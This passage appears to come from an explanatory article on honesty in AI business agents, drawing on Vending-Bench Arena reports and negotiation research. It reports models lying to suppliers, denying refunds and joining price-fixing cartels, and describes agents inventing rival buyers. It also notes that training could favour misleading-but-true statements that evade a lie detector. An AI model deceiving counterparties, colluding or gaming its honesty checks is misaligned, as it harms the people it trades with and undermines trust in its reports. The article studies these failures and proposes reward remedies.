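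Models from other companies provide better counterexamples. In the Arena rounds that Andon Labs ran for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices and finished ahead of Fable 5. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in an earlier round. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relays a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that it did so with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison, but Andon Labs' own report on Fable 5 also supports the general point that a model can compete well in this simulation without joining a cartel.

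TechFeed reports that Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, but good conduct in general tests may not carry over to business. An agent could be honest with the person it works for and still lie to a supplier when its instructions stress profit.

### Rewarding profit and honesty together

In principle, requiring honesty can never raise the most an agent could earn, because an agent that is free to lie can also tell the truth. Any loss in earnings from honesty should be smaller when the counterparty can check claims or will remember a lie in the next deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents faced neither constraint, because every negotiation was separate and they had no memory of earlier ones.

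The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for lying from the reward:

reward = share of surplus − λ × number of false claims detected

Suppose that inventing another buyer raises the bicycle seller's price by $60, which is 0.1 of the $600 surplus. If the detector catches every lie, any penalty (λ) above 0.1 makes this lie unprofitable. If it catches half of them, the penalty must be above 0.2. In a simulation, a detector can check many claims exactly, because the researchers decide whether another buyer exists. Statements that are technically true but misleading are harder to catch, and training would favour them if the detector missed them. If the detector flags truthful statements, the agent can avoid penalties by saying less.

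Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite an early example of this approach from 2022, in which Liao and colleagues trained a bargaining agent with a hand-coded falsehood detector and a reward term that discouraged lying. The agent ran on T5, which is much older than current language models, so the result may not carry over to them. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was developing training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. The reports on Opus 5 do not say whether it received that training.

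To measure how much honesty reduces profit, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same deals, one with the penalty and one without, and compare their profits and false claims. The test should include opponents that neither copy met in training, because a lie that works on an untrained 8B model may fail against a counterparty that asks for proof. It should also include scammers, because Opus 4.8 lost much of its money to them and an agent trained to be honest still has to recognise when others are lying.
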